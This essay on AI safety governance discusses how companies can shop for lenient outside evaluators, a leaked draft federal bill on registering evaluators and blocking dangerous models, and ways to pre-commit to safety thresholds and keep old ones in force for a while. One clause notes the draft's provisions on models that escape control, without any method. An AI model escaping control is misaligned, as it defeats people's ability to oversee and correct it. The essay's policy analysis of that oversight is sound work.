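An outside evaluator can correct a company's judgment only if the company can't easily replace the evaluator. Suppose a model is a borderline case, and each evaluator has a 70% chance of objecting to it. A company that can try n evaluators and use the most favorable one will get an approval with probability

P = 1 − 0.7^n

If each evaluator independently has a 30% chance of giving a company a favorable result, a company that hires five has an 83% chance of getting at least one. Real evaluators would see much of the same evidence, so they would agree more often than this calculation assumes. But even a company that hires only one can choose a firm with a reputation for being lenient.

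The risk of test-setters adjusting a test in their own favor was at the center of a dispute over a draft federal bill. Anthropic had been circulating the draft in Congress, and Politico published it on October 16, 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that evaluators would register with the Commerce Department. AI companies could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have to report it within 72 hours.

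The draft set no standards for evaluators and required no license, so evaluators could certify themselves. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, quotes Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, who expects auditors to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits" at the lowest price. The rule about payment doesn't prevent this, because an evaluator who is paid regardless of the result still wants the company's business next year. The duty to report helps in an emergency, but few disagreements over a threshold would count as emergencies.

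The main rival to Anthropic's draft is the FRONTIER Act, which would require independent audits, risk-management frameworks and incident reports, with stricter duties for larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Hashim says the act has the standards and licensing that Anthropic's draft lacks, but that Anthropic's draft has better provisions on security, on models that escape control and on automated AI research. OpenAI has endorsed a requirement for outside safety reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

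The draft also made it hard for anyone to overrule a company. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to convince a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. The court would not have to defer to the department or the evaluators, and it would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft didn't require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

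Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, defended the draft in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Cimino argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and open to abuse, so courts should apply a meaningful standard, though not one so high that the power is never used. Cimino added that the harm threshold came directly from California law. The numbers did, but California uses them to define the risks a company must plan for, whereas the draft makes them part of what the government must prove before it can act.

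The draft therefore put the burden of proof on whoever thinks a model is dangerous. Anthropic did the reverse in 2025, when it added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them. Mowshowitz argues that catastrophic risks call for blocking a model first and arguing afterward, especially since an evaluator chosen by the company might be the government's only source of information inside the company. Mowshowitz also worries about abuse, noting that the government had already acted against Claude Fable 5 without a formal procedure. A temporary block followed by a quick court hearing would address both concerns better than the draft did.

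Anthropic promised to rewrite the part that overrides state laws, and Cimino said the new wording would make it clearer that states can set standards for evaluators. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Amodei warned against trusting big technology companies to regulate themselves in a November 30 essay. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September.

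A license wouldn't be enough if evaluators saw only the records a company chose to keep. In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026) argues that auditors need real independence and records made at the time. For danger thresholds, the most useful record would be a dated list of every test the company planned and ran, including those it left out of its report. Kaplan and Irvin needed to know each trial's intended main outcome to see that 12 trials had succeeded on a secondary one.

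### When a fixed criterion is wrong

The obvious objection to fixing criteria in advance is that it locks in any mistakes they contain. Some of the AI companies' first thresholds were badly worded, and holding a company to them for years would waste effort it could spend on real dangers.

Kaplan and Irvin mention a medical trial from the 1970s, the Coronary Drug Project, that found no reduction in deaths during its planned follow-up. Researchers who kept tracking the patients found fewer deaths among those who had taken niacin, a vitamin. Under a strict rule, this later result didn't count as a success, so the rule might have hidden a useful drug. But the rule didn't stop anyone from testing niacin again. A registered trial published in 2011, AIM-HIGH, found no significant benefit from adding it to modern treatment. Those patients were also taking statins, which doctors couldn't yet prescribe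 in the 1970s, so the earlier finding may still have been right for its time.

Companies could follow the same principle by committing to criteria for one model at a time. A company would publish its threshold, tests and cut-off scores before testing began. If it found a mistake, it could correct the criteria for the next model. It could make the criteria stricter at any time, because the rule only needs to stop companies from being less careful than they promised.

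A company could also keep the old threshold in use beside the new one for a while. In the weaker version of this rule, the company would only have to report whether a model met each threshold. Anthropic changed its threshold for advanced biological weapons two weeks before it released Mythos 5. Under this rule, it would have had to say whether Mythos 5 met the previous threshold, which nobody outside the company can now determine. If the model met only the old threshold, Anthropic could have explained why that threshold was wrong, and readers could have judged the explanation against a real case.

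Applying both the old and new rules would take little extra work when only the wording changes, because the company can assess the same evidence twice. It takes more work when the tests change too, though usually much less than developing the new tests did. NIST did this in 2006, scoring one set of answers both ways.

In the stronger version, the stricter threshold would apply until the overlap ended. A company could no longer avoid a safeguard by rewriting the rule just before a release, but it would have to keep using a bad threshold for longer. Six months might be a reasonable limit for the overlap, since that would have covered at least one major release after most of the recent revisions. The weaker version seems worth adopting for every change. The stronger one makes more sense for changes that loosen a threshold a model is about to reach, where the company has the most to gain.

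Neither version would prevent a company from judging its model leniently under both thresholds. An overlap also provides little information once every new model clearly meets the old threshold, so it needs an end date. And using the old threshold for another six months won't help if it was too vague to apply.
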